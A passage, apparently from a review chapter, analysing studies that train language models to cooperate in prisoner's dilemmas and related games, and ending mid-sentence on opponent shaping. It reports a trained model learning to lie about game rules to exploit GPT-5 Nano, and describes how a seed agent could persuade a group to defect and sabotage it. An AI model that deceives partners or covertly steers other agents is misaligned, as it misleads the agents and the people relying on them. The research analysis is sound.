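Cooperating is better than defecting if 3 > 4 − 3k when the other player cooperates, and if 3k > 1 when the other player defects. Both conditions hold when k is greater than 1/3. Lu and colleagues set k to 1/2, which would make cooperation worth 3 and defection 2.5 when the other player cooperates, and 1.5 and 1 when the other player defects.

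The same threshold of 1/3 appears in Kundu and colleagues' model of similar players, where b was the probability that the other player would make the same switch. The algebra is identical, but b measures what a player believes, while k measures what it values. A player who cooperates because of a high b will stop after learning that the partner will defect anyway. An agent with a high k doesn't expect its move to influence anyone. In the running example, it cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect, so that partner can exploit it in every round.

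### From the formula to 400 examples

Lu and colleagues built their training data from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The model is equally likely to get either role. It therefore has to state a complete plan: what it would do as the first player, how it would respond to cooperation, and how it would respond to defection. For a whole plan x, the formula becomes

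(1 − k) · Σ η(x, y, z) · π(z) + k · Σ η(x, x, z) · π(z).

Here y is how the agent expects the other player to behave, and the sums run over every possible course of the game, z. π(z) is the agent's payoff from z, and η is the probability of z given the two players' plans.

In the sequential game, a universalising agent doesn't always cooperate. For example, mutual cooperation might give each player 45 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator 10. If both players plan to cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second, one gets 10 points and the other 90. Since the roles are random, each can expect 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. An agent that cares enough about what happens if everyone follows its plan will therefore sometimes exploit the other player, and accept being exploited when the roles are reversed.

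Each version of GPT-4o received 400 examples with different payoffs, all whole numbers between 0 and 100. A program calculated the best plan for each example, assuming that other players behave like the 112 people in an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger. According to the program's figures, those people cooperated 33% of the time when they played first, 28% after the other player had cooperated, and 11% after the other player had defected.

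Many payoffs would teach the model little because the target agent would choose the same plan as a pure altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. So 320 of the 400 examples came from games in which the target agent's best plan differed from the plans of these other types. The remaining 80 were random. The example answers included the step-by-step calculation behind the plan, so the model was trained to imitate the reasoning as well as the final move. The options had neutral names such as LEFT and WEST.

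### What the training changed

Lu and colleagues tested the models on six versions each of three games, running every version 50 times. Besides the sequential prisoner's dilemma, they used the trust game (one player invests, the other returns money or keeps it) and the ultimatum game. In the latter, the first player proposes either an equal split of 100 points or an unequal one. The second player can reject the unequal offer, which leaves both with 10 points. All figures are percentages:

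| Player | Cooperates first | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Invests | Returns money | Offers equal split | Accepts unequal offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 | 44 | 33 | 51 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 97 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, selfish prompt | 66 | 100 | 34 | 92 | 97 | 85 | 95 |
| GPT-4o, universalising prompt | 99 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 |
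| Trained to be self-interested | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 56 |
| Trained to universalise | 98 | 89 | 6 | 99 | 88 | 100 | 49 |

The moral training didn't make GPT-4o more cooperative, because the model already cooperated almost every time unless the other player had defected. If anything, it became slightly less cooperative. The self-interested training had a much clearer effect: after 400 examples, GPT-4o never returned cooperation, though it always had when it was only prompted to be purely self-interested. A small dataset can therefore completely change how a model responds to cooperation, but this doesn't show that the same method would make a selfish model cooperate. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini would have been a harder test, since they cooperated in only 1 to 2% of first moves, but Lu and colleagues didn't train them.

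Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, call the untrained GPT-4o "nice but naïve", because its choices hardly depend on the payoffs or on what it expects others to do. The universalising version was somewhat more sensitive to the payoffs. It returned cooperation 32% of the time in the game where mutual cooperation earns only 45 points, compared with 100% in the other five games. But one of those five paid 55 for mutual cooperation and 20 for mutual defection, with the other two payoffs still at 90 and 10. The model returned cooperation every time there, even though the formula, applied to its reported beliefs about other players, gives this plan a value of about 53, compared with about 58 for cooperating first but defecting second.

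Training was also only partly successful in the trust game. In two of the six versions, the players receive the same total whether the second player returns the money or keeps it. Universalising then gives no reason to return it, and self-interest favours keeping it. The trained model kept the money 70% of the time in one of these versions but never in the other.

In the ultimatum game, neither version followed its formula. A self-interested player should accept any offer above the 10 points it gets by rejecting, but the self-interested model rejected an offer of 15 points in all 50 runs. The untrained model had accepted that offer about half the time. Lu and colleagues note that a universalising player should propose the unequal split and accept any offer, because both roles are equally likely and the average is 50 either way. Their universalising model behaved more like someone with a strong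 sense of fairness, always proposing the equal split and almost always rejecting the offer of 15.

The self-interested model also always cooperated when it moved first. This can make sense if the other player is likely enough to reciprocate, but the model's own estimates of that likelihood were too low to justify it. In the game with 45 points for mutual cooperation, its estimates imply an average of about 27 points for cooperating first and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the filter caused this, since it selected many games in which cooperating first was the right choice. The model may have learned to cooperate first out of habit instead of working out the best move each time.

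To summarise the changes, they estimated which weights in a broader utility function would best explain each model's choices. The estimate of k rose from 0.05 in the untrained model to 0.41 in the universalising one, close to the target of 0.5. It also rose in the self-interested model, to 0.17, although the target was zero. The weight for discomfort at getting more than the other player fell from 0.61 to 0.22 in the self-interested model, as intended. So the training changed the models in recognisable ways but didn't make either one follow its formula exactly.

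The models' beliefs about others changed too, in a way the training examples don't explain. Every example assumed that 33% of first players cooperate, but after training, the universalising model estimated 85% on average, close to its own cooperation rate of 98%. It seems to have learned, in part, to expect others to act as it does, although the formula only involves valuing plans that would work well if they did. Even a selfish player with such optimistic beliefs would often cooperate first. The model also returned cooperation 89% of the time, which is better evidence of a moral preference because a selfish second player always earns more by defecting.

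Chen and colleagues argue that training from a formula makes the designer's choice easy to inspect. A regulator could measure how much weight a model gives to universalising, using games that the developer didn't choose. They add that this measurement is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside those games. The ultimatum results are a reason to take this condition seriously.

### Teaching a model to persuade

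In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cooperate and to persuade others to cooperate, then placed this seed agent in a group of unmodified models. If the method works, a designer can influence a group without access to the other agents' weights or prompts, which would be useful where different companies run the agents.

The study used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, a team chooses Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). Both teams gain 3 points if both choose Black and lose 3 if both choose Red. If only one team chooses Red, it gains 6 points and the other loses 6. Defecting therefore earns a team 3 points more than cooperating, whatever the other team chooses. Scores are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10, so defecting is most tempting in the last round. Two teams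 that cooperate throughout earn a combined 150 points.

Team members speak in turn, each giving a recommendation and reasons. They then vote simultaneously, and the majority decides. After every round, the program deletes the discussion and keeps only the result. A seed's arguments therefore have to persuade teammates within a single round, or spread because teammates repeat them.

To choose a teacher, the researchers had seven models play five versions of the game. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest average joint score, 127 out of 150. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, had the lowest, 25. The researchers chose it as the student because it would be the hardest to improve.

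The training data came from 10,000 simulated games, set in stories about climate policy, a pandemic, AI safety research, economic relief and technical standards. A special prompt instructed Kimi-K2 to write ideal contributions to the team's discussion. The model had to analyse the situation, respond to earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams, and persuade without threatening retaliation. It also had to keep cooperating after the other team exploited it, and end every answer with a vote for cooperation. In one sample, the speaker agrees with a colleague about long-term benefits, warns that defecting would destroy trust, and answers another colleague's worry about being exploited. Each round yielded up to three examples, for a total of as many as 300,000.

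### What the filter selects for

Hsing and colleagues then scored the material. The share of rounds in which the seed's team voted to cooperate and the joint score each counted for 30%. Another 20% depended on whether the other team cooperated after the seed's team did, and the last 20% on how often the seed's team cooperated immediately after the other team defected. They also removed answers that argued for retaliation or reasoned only from results.

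The last part of the score penalizes conditional cooperation. A tit-for-tat player, who defects after every defection, would get zero on it, while a player who always cooperates gets full marks. Hsing and colleagues call this quality robustness, meaning that the cooperation survives bad treatment, but it is the opposite of resistance to exploitation.

The score for influencing the other team is also less informative than it sounds. Of the nine scripted opponents the researchers list, only tit-for-tat reacts to what the seed's team does. The others follow a fixed pattern or choose at random, so the team could not have made them more cooperative. The discussion between teammates provides more useful lessons in persuasion.

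The researchers used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than updating all the weights. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices. They trained Qwen3-14B for three passes over the data to reproduce Kimi-K2's answers word by word.

### One seed in a team of five

A team of five unmodified Qwen3-14B models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a seed raised the rate to 62.2%, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6%. These figures are averages over three versions of the game that were not in the training data.

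Part of the increase would happen even if the seed convinced nobody, because the seed also votes. If five members voted independently and the team cooperated 24.8% of the time, each member would vote to cooperate about 36% of the time. If one member then always voted to cooperate, only two of the other four would need to do the same, and the team would cooperate about 45% of the time. This is a rough benchmark, because the members hear each other and so don't vote independently, but it suggests that one extra vote could account for around half of the gain.

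The researchers also replaced the seed with other models and gave them a prompt with cooperative principles, such as caring equally about everyone's welfare and preferring to be exploited rather than to exploit others. Unmodified Qwen3-14B did worse with this prompt than the trained seed did. Surprisingly, Kimi-K2, the seed's teacher model, also did worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the seed when given an ordinary prompt but better when given the cooperative one.

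In this comparison, a very capable model with a paragraph of instructions was more effective than fine-tuning. Hsing and colleagues reply that a proprietary model isn't a practical starting point for open systems, and that training, unlike prompting, gives a model skills of argument. The first point depends on the system, since many companies already pay for access to such models. The second fits the result for Kimi-K2 but not the one for Gemini. A fairer summary is that fine-tuning made a small, cheap model competitive with a much stronger one.

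### Does the vote matter, or the argument?

To separate the two, Hsing and colleagues muted the seeds. A muted seed could announce its vote during the discussion but not give reasons.

| | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 3 seeds | 4 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, normal (%) | 62 | 82 | 89 | 98 |
| Cooperation, muted (%) | 38 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint score, muted | −31 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that argument drives the effect, and the difference between the two conditions is large. But the muted results for three and four seeds don't fit the description of the test. Three seeds are a majority in a team of five, so if they all vote for cooperation, the team should cooperate in 100% of rounds, however the other two members vote.

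One possible explanation is that muted seeds often voted to defect. They may have been less committed to cooperation when they didn't have to argue for it, which would mean the training tied the vote to the speech. Another is that the muted figures are averages over both teams. If one team always cooperates and the other always defects, the average is 50% and the joint score is exactly 0, as in the table. In that case, the muted seeds controlled their own team completely, and the normal and muted rates aren't comparable.

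The other team's identity also affects what a high cooperation rate means. According to a note in the paper, the main experiments used an opponent that always defects. Over a whole game against this opponent, a team scores −150 points if it always cooperates and −75 if it always defects. Cooperating raises the joint score from −150 to 0, but the opponent gains 225 points and the cooperating team loses 75. If this was the opponent, a high cooperation rate means that the seed persuaded its team to let itself be exploited.

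Two other results support the role of argument more clearly. The researchers recorded how unmodified teammates changed their intended votes after hearing the seeds. With one seed, 61 changes were towards cooperation and 28 were away from it, while with four seeds, all 37 changes were towards it. A lone seed's speeches evidently put some teammates off, but they persuaded more.

The second result is that in teams of ten or fifteen, a single seed raised cooperation from between 40 and 60% to at least 98%. One vote counts for much less in a team of fifteen than in a team of five, so the seed's vote can't explain the increase. Hsing and colleagues suggest that in a larger team the argument reaches more teammates, who then repeat it. However, each figure comes from only five runs, and in teams of five the effect of one seed ranged from 4 to 42 percentage points depending on the story.

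### Checks on the training

To test whether fine-tuning on almost any careful reasoning would make Qwen3-14B a better team member, the researchers trained a control version with the same settings on 10,607 examples of general reasoning. With zero to five of these control models in the team, cooperation was 25, 41, 35, 30, 29 and 31%. Five control models cooperated only slightly more than five unmodified ones, while five cooperative seeds reached 95.6%.

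This is good evidence that the content of the examples made the difference. The control is not a perfect match, because the cooperative dataset may have been almost thirty times as large and the control didn't involve any team discussion. A control trained on the same game, with equally persuasive speeches for whichever move Kimi-K2 preferred, would show whether practice in debating helps by itself. The 41% rate with one control model also shows how much these rates can move without any cooperative training.

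The training didn't noticeably damage the model's other abilities in two standard tests. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the scores before and after differed by one problem. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, the original model and the seed each solved 83, though 13 of the tasks the seed solved were ones the original had missed. Neither test involves an opponent, so they don't show whether the seed can still bargain hard when its user needs it to.

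### A seed that argues for defection

The method works for defection as well as cooperation. Hsing and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same teacher, but with speeches in favour of defecting. When they placed one such seed among unmodified copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, cooperation fell from 62% of rounds to 13%.

By the same benchmark of independent votes, one certain vote for defection would lower the team's cooperation rate from 62% to about 42%, so most of the 49-point drop probably came from persuasion. Cooperative seeds had raised cooperation among the same Llama models by about 27 to 34 points. The defecting seed had more room to change the result and an easier case to make, since defecting earns a team more points whatever the other team does.

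Someone who wants to sabotage a group of agents would therefore only need to get one agent into the discussion. To train that agent, they would need an open model and a teacher that will write the speeches, but no access to the other agents. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that the same procedure could spread deceptive or otherwise harmful behaviour. The risk is highest in the open systems for which they propose cooperative seeds, because nobody controls who joins. An operator could verify who runs each agent, or have the agents vote both before and after the discussion to reveal sudden changes of opinion.

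Even a cooperative seed can do harm if the group's cooperation hurts outsiders, as price-fixing does. The reasoning in its training examples is based on the combined welfare of the two teams, and the score doesn't include anyone else's welfare.

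## Reinforcement learning with rewards that express a moral rule

Reinforcement learning only requires a way to score the model's answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires someone to produce a good answer to every example. Trainers can design the score so that exploiting others doesn't raise it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the running example. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It is tiny by current standards, but they chose it because many agents will probably run on people's own devices, which only have room for small models.

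### One training step

The prompt contains the payoff table, with cooperating labelled action1 and defecting labelled action2. It never mentions cooperation, defection or the prisoner's dilemma, because the researchers didn't want the model to repeat what its training data said about a famous game. The prompt then gives both players' previous moves and points, and asks what the model would do "in order to achieve the highest possible score in points". The model must answer with one of the labels, without explaining its choice.

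The model can write only two tokens (pieces of words), just enough for a label. If it writes anything else, it gets a reward of −6, lower than the reward for any legal move. If the answer is legal, the program looks up the opponent's move, calculates the reward and puts both moves into the next prompt. In some runs the opponent played tit-for-tat, and in others it was a second language model learning at the same time.

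After five rounds with tit-for-tat, or three with another learning model, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the weights. It compares each reward with the reward it expected, and makes an answer more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. Let A be this difference, and r the answer's new probability divided by its old one. PPO then tries to increase

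min(r · A, clip(r) · A),

where clip(r) is r kept within a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The algorithm gains nothing by pushing the ratio beyond this range, so a few lucky rounds can't change the model much in one update.

A second safeguard limits how far the model drifts from the original over the whole of training. If the trained model gives its answer the probability p and the original model would have given it p₀, the program subtracts β · log(p / p₀) from the reward. For example, if training raises the probability of action1 from 50% to 90%, the program subtracts 0.59β from the reward for choosing action1. That is about 0.12 points when β is 0.2, one of the starting values the researchers tried. Averaged over the model's answers, this penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

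Each training run had 1,000 updates and 5,000 moves against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues repeated each kind of training five times and used low-rank adaptation, the same low-compute method that Hsing and colleagues used.

### Four rewards for the same game

The selfish reward is the model's own points. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, since utilitarianism judges actions by the total welfare they produce. Deontological theories judge actions by whether they follow a duty or rule, and the rule here is not to defect against someone who has just cooperated. The deontological reward is −3 points if the model breaks this rule and 0 otherwise. The combined reward is the sum of the selfish and deontological rewards.

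The fine depends on the other player's previous move, because the players move at the same time and the model can't see the current one. The deontological and combined rewards therefore each need two columns.

| Model's move, other's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological, other cooperated last time | Deontological, other defected last time | Combined, other cooperated last time | Combined, other defected last time |
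|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

With the utilitarian reward, cooperation dominates by 2 points, so there is no dilemma left.

The deontological reward is much less demanding. It only penalizes defecting against a cooperator, so after the other player has defected, the model gets 0 whatever it does. A player who always cooperates, one who plays tit-for-tat and one who tosses a coin after each of the other player's defections would all get a perfect score.

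Under the combined reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting if the other player cooperated last time, and 1 point less if they defected. A player who maximises this reward one round at a time will therefore play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect.

### What the model learned

With the selfish reward, Gemma learned to defect almost every time, even against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but constant defection is a poor response to tit-for-tat unless the game is about to end. Over five rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent that starts by cooperating, always cooperating earns 15 points and always defecting earns 8. If the opponent starts by defecting, the totals are 12 and 5.

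The model probably learned the worse strategy because the reward for each move counted only the points from that round. Defecting earned an extra point immediately, while the opponent's retaliation came a round later and lowered the reward for the next move. If the training had credited each move with its later consequences, even the selfish reward could have led to cooperation with this opponent, so this result doesn't show that a model trained on its own points will always learn to defect.

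The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, as expected from the table. With the deontological reward, the model quickly learned to almost never defect against cooperators. It also cooperated more in general, although the reward gave it no reason to. This may be a side effect of training against tit-for-tat, because a model that cooperates with this opponent nearly always finds that the other player cooperated last time. It therefore gets little practice in responding to defection and may simply cooperate then too.

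With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and mostly avoided the forbidden kind of defection. Tit-for-tat would also produce this cooperation rate here, so the rate may not reflect a compromise between points and morality. Each set of rounds began with randomly chosen previous moves. Two tit-for-tat players who start that way cooperate throughout in a quarter of cases, defect throughout in another quarter, and alternate in the rest, so each cooperates half the time on average.

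When two models learned together, the results were similar for the selfish and deontological rewards, with slightly more defection for the other two.

After training, the researchers let the models play against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions relabelled action3 and action4. This showed a difference that had mostly been hidden against a tit-for-tat opponent. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even after a defection, whereas the deontological model mostly defected after a defection. (Their choices in four other simple games were broadly similar.) A constant defector could therefore exploit the utilitarian model in nearly every round. The utilitarian reward favours this outcome over mutual defection, because the two players' points total 4 instead of 2. The model is easy to exploit because of the rule that the trainers chose, not because the training failed.

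We don't know how much more cooperative any of these models became, because untrained Gemma mostly failed to answer with a legal label. The training had to teach it the answer format as well as a strategy. Prompts describing the moral values didn't help the untrained model produce legal labels, so we can't tell from this study whether training works better than prompting. In about one in six of the early training runs, the model never produced a legal label, and the researchers left these runs out of the results.

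### Retraining a selfish model

A developer may already have a model that behaves selfishly and want to correct it. To simulate this, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma with the selfish reward for 500 updates and then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They call this unlearning, by which they mean a change of priorities rather than the removal of knowledge.

After the switch from a selfish to a moral reward, the models became more cooperative, both with tit-for-tat and with another learning model, but not as cooperative as models that had a moral reward from the start. The switch to the utilitarian reward was especially unstable, perhaps because the utilitarian strategy takes longer to learn.

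The retrained models had only half as many updates with the moral reward as the models trained only on that reward, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A comparison with models that had 500 moral updates and no selfish phase would be needed to show whether the selfish phase left a lasting obstacle. In one passage about the later tests, the paper describes the retrained models as playing similarly to those trained only with a moral reward, but in another it reports that every model without purely moral training fell further short of the best possible moral score. A selfish strategy learned in this way still seems largely reversible, at least in a small model that learned it only recently.

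### A prompt that asks for points

The prompt's instruction is to get the highest possible score, whichever reward the program applies. In their conference slides, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) assume that the agent gets its goal from prompting and fine-tuning together. These two sources agree under the selfish reward but can conflict under a moral one. If the other player has just cooperated, defecting will earn the model an extra point in the coming round, which seems to fit the prompt, but it will also bring a 3-point penalty under the deontological reward.

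A model trained this way might learn a limit on how it pursues points, much as a salesperson can try to sell as much as possible without lying to customers. This would be the most useful outcome because the agent would still work for its user.

Or the model might learn to interpret the question as being about the whole game instead of the next round, since cooperating with tit-for-tat earns the most points over several rounds. It would then be more far-sighted but no more moral. It might also just learn to ignore the instruction in the prompt, which could be a problem if it ignored other instructions too.

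The least interesting possibility is that it learns which label to write. The payoff table was identical in every training prompt, and action1 always meant cooperating. Gemma could therefore earn the full utilitarian reward by writing action1 every time. For the deontological and combined rewards, it only had to look at the other player's last move. No reward required it to read the payoffs. (Lu and colleagues' training examples, by contrast, had 400 different sets of payoffs.)

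Two further tests by Tennant and colleagues suggest that this explains a good part of the result. In the first, they swapped the meanings of the two training labels, so that action1 meant defecting, and changed the payoff table to match. The models largely kept choosing the same labels, which made the selfish model appear very moral and the moral models appear selfish.

The second test used the new labels but changed the order of the table's rows and columns. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. But reversing both made the selfish model cooperate as often as it had previously defected, and it appeared more cooperative than the models with moral training. A simple habit like always picking the label in the bottom row doesn't explain this, because reversing the rows alone would then have changed its choices too. Still, a player who understood the payoffs wouldn't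 change strategy just because the table was laid out differently.

This makes the success with action3 and action4 less reassuring, since action3 took action1's place in the table and also has the lower number. Teaching a rule about exploitation rather than labels would probably require varying the payoffs, labels and layout throughout training. Changing the question would also help, because a model that has learned a moral limit should respond differently from one that has learned to ignore the question when the prompt asks for the highest joint score, or for no score at all.

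### Written rules and human preferences

Companies usually teach language models values differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions become the reward. Nobody has to write the values down. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives the example of toxic language, which this method reduced without anyone having to define toxicity for every possible sentence.

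When a model is trained on human ratings, nobody can directly see which values it is learning. Those values depend on who the raters are, and raters disagree with each other. Collecting ratings is expensive, and the model may find answers that score well but aren't what the raters wanted, a problem called reward hacking. Anthropic's Constitutional AI falls between this method and rewards that state a moral rule explicitly. A language model judges answers by principles written in plain language, but it is still hard to inspect how a principle leads to a particular score.

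With a formula, anyone can calculate in advance which behaviour the training will favour, and sometimes find a flaw. For example, Tennant and colleagues also describe a reward for equality. If the players earn a and b points, it is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

In the running example, this reward is 1 when both players cooperate and 0 when only one does. It is also 1 when both defect, because they get an equal 1 point each, so it doesn't favor mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Another of the paper's rewards, for kindness, gives a fixed bonus for every cooperative move, whatever happens to either player.

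They also suggest mixing the two. With equal weights and a bonus of 1, the model gets a reward of 1 for cooperating with a cooperator, 0 for defecting against one, and 0.5 for either move against a defector. The mixture therefore encourages cooperation with cooperators and gives no incentive either way against defectors, which is nearly the deontological rule again. Discovering something like this about a reward learned from human preferences would take a lot of testing.

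But a formula can only use what the program can measure. The utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs, and outside a game there is no payoff table to show how many points a supplier loses when an agent negotiates a lower price. The deontological reward is easier to use because the program only has to remember the other player's last move, but someone still has to decide which moves count as defecting. A high opening offer could be exploitation or ordinary bargaining, and it would be much easier for a human rater to judge this from the conversation than for someone to write a formula that distinguishes the two.

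A clearly defined reward also doesn't make it clear what the model has learned. Gemma's utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, but it took the test with swapped labels to show that the model hadn't learned to base its choices on that sum.

### Richer rewards and larger models

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, replaced the game with written dilemmas and rewarded the model's reasoning as well as its choices. They used 680 situations in which people disagree about which of two actions is right. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each situation as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a good person would do. Its choices became the correct answers. In one situation, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, and the other two answers are to refuse.

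An and Du then trained three versions of Qwen3-4B, one for each theory. A version earned 3 points for choosing its theory's answer, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's typical words in its reasoning, up to 2 points. A wrong decision could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right decision without any of those words. The algorithm generated four answers to each dilemma and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

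They tested the versions on 50 dilemmas that weren't in the training data and gave each version a score from 0 to 1 for each of the three theories, with the scores adding up to 1. The utilitarian version's score for utilitarianism rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and the deontological version's score for deontology rose from 0.21 to 0.66. Training for virtue ethics didn't improve that score, perhaps because the model already favored virtue ethics, scoring 0.59 before training.

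These are large changes, but the scores overstate them somewhat. An and Du calculate each score from the three rates of agreement, so it isn't a percentage of decisions. Their formula has an adjustable setting, the temperature, and lower temperatures exaggerate differences. At a temperature of 1, no score could exceed 0.58, so they must have used a lower temperature. They also report each version's best score during training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontological version's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

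*MoralReason* shows that this type of training doesn't require a payoff table. But its correct answers come from Claude, so the rule is no longer a formula that anyone can check. Its dilemmas also have no other player, so we can't tell whether the trained versions would be better partners in a game.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, returned to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with larger models, including Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has more than ten times as many parameters as the model Tennant and colleagues used. One version received its own points plus a moral reward for its moves, and another received its own points plus a moral reward for its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 based on whether it was sound, followed a consistent moral rule and supported the chosen move.

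The larger model had very little room to improve, because it already cooperated with tit-for-tat in more than 95% of rounds before training. In one set of runs, the moral reward for moves applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers. Cooperation reached 97.6% with this reward and 98.3% with the reward for reasoning, compared with 95 to 96% with random rewards. A prisoner's dilemma with a friendly opponent is evidently too easy to teach such a model much about cooperation. Lu and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4o.

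Singh also tested the models on 30 written moral scenarios, scoring the harm, deception and selfishness of their choices on a scale where lower is better. The 27B model improved from 0.048 to 0.035 with the reward for moves and to 0.032 with the reward for reasoning. In the paper's table, the reasoning reward gave the lowest score only for the 27B model, although Singh claims it did so for all models. The 9B model's score worsened from 0.050 to 0.067. All of these differences are small for 30 scenarios.

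Training with either moral reward also lowered the 27B model's accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, from 78% to 66.5%. Training on its own points alone left it at 77.5%. The 9B model's accuracy rose slightly. Singh checked that the 27B model's answers were still readable, so the drop came from changed judgments, not garbled text. It is odd that a reward that so rarely applied changed so many answers.

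The reward for reasoning applied to every answer, so it gave the model much more to learn from. But it brings back the main weakness of learned rewards, which is that the model may pick up whatever style the judge scores highly, such as naming an ethical theory or writing at length. Singh did not compare Claude's grades with human moral judgments.

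## Training several models together

Most of the models in the previous section learned while their opponent followed a fixed strategy. If several companies train agents to get the best results for their own users, all the agents change at once, and each one's best strategy depends on what the others are learning. Even models that start out cooperative tend to end up defecting when each learns only from its own points.

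### How cooperation wears away

In the running example, when a player switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 1 point and the other player loses 3, whichever move the other player makes. Suppose two models each cooperate in 90% of rounds, regardless of what happened before. Each earns 2.8 points per round on average. Because defecting earns a point more, training makes both of them defect more often. When they cooperate in half the rounds, they earn 2 points each, and at 10% they earn only 1.2. Neither model can stop this decline alone, since cooperating more would lower its own score.

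Retaliation can make cooperating the higher-scoring choice if training also counts points from later rounds. Suppose a defection lowers the chance that the other player cooperates in the next round by d, and the algorithm multiplies next-round points by a discount factor γ. Defecting then gains 1 point now and loses 3γd points later, so cooperating scores higher only if d is greater than 1/(3γ), or about 0.37 when γ is 0.9. A tit-for-tat partner has a d of 1, well above that threshold. But a model that is friendly to everyone and rarely retaliates has a d close to 0, so its partner scores higher by defecting.

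*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models go through the same decline. Small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were trained on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which the moves were labelled A and B and a lone defector got 5 points. Each model played both sides and learned from its own points, including those from later rounds. All the models at first scored higher than they would have under mutual defection, then drifted down to that level. Randomising the game's length made no difference, so the decline probably didn't depend on a foreseeable last round.

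The researchers also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which the players have to talk. In each round, two players divide 10 coins. Each secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then privately asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests. At the end of the round, it reveals both hands and both requests, so the players can respond to lies and greed in the next round.

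The pair earns the most if both players tell the truth and the one who values the coins more takes them all. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, but since each player has the winning hand about half the time, both average 50 points per round. If both always ask for all 10 coins, they get 5 each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If a greedy player is paired with an honest cooperator, the greedy player averages 52.5, only 2.5 more than if both cooperated, and the cooperator averages 25, which is 25 less.

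Selfish training led to greedy play here too. The models exchanged truthful messages about their hands but then both requested all the coins, so honest communication was not enough to produce cooperation.

Qwen 2.5 7B also learned to lie when Piche and colleagues trained it against an unchanging copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. After about 150 training steps, Qwen began to earn more than its partner, and the gap kept growing. It sometimes misstated which hand beats which to claim the coins, and GPT-5 Nano accepted this. The result comes from a single run, because playing against a commercial model is expensive, but Qwen also learned to trick a larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, in the same way. GPT-5 Nano had hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, so a low cooperation rate doesn't protect a model from a partner that has learned to deceive it.

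### Rewarding the total

The simplest remedy is to reward every model with the sum of all players' points. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way earned the maximum with each other. But when Piche and colleagues paired them with selfishly trained models, the selfish models exploited them easily.

As with the utilitarian reward for a single trained model, the cause is that giving in to a greedy partner raises the total, here from 55 points per round to 77.5. Summed rewards make sense if one company trains all the agents and can keep others out, but in an open market they produce agents that are easy to exploit.

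### Rewarding moves that shape the other player

Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for how a player's moves change what the other player will learn. If a player rewards cooperation and punishes defection, a partner that learns only from its own points will learn that cooperating earns it more. An early method, LOLA (2018), calculated how the opponent's next update would depend on the player's actions. Small networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat. However, the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

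Advantage Alignment achieves something similar with a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses each player's advantage, which is how much better the player can expect to do from this round onwards, given the moves just made, than it could expect before them. Let Aₜ be the player's own advantage in round t and Bₜ the other player's. As with PPO, a positive advantage makes a move more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

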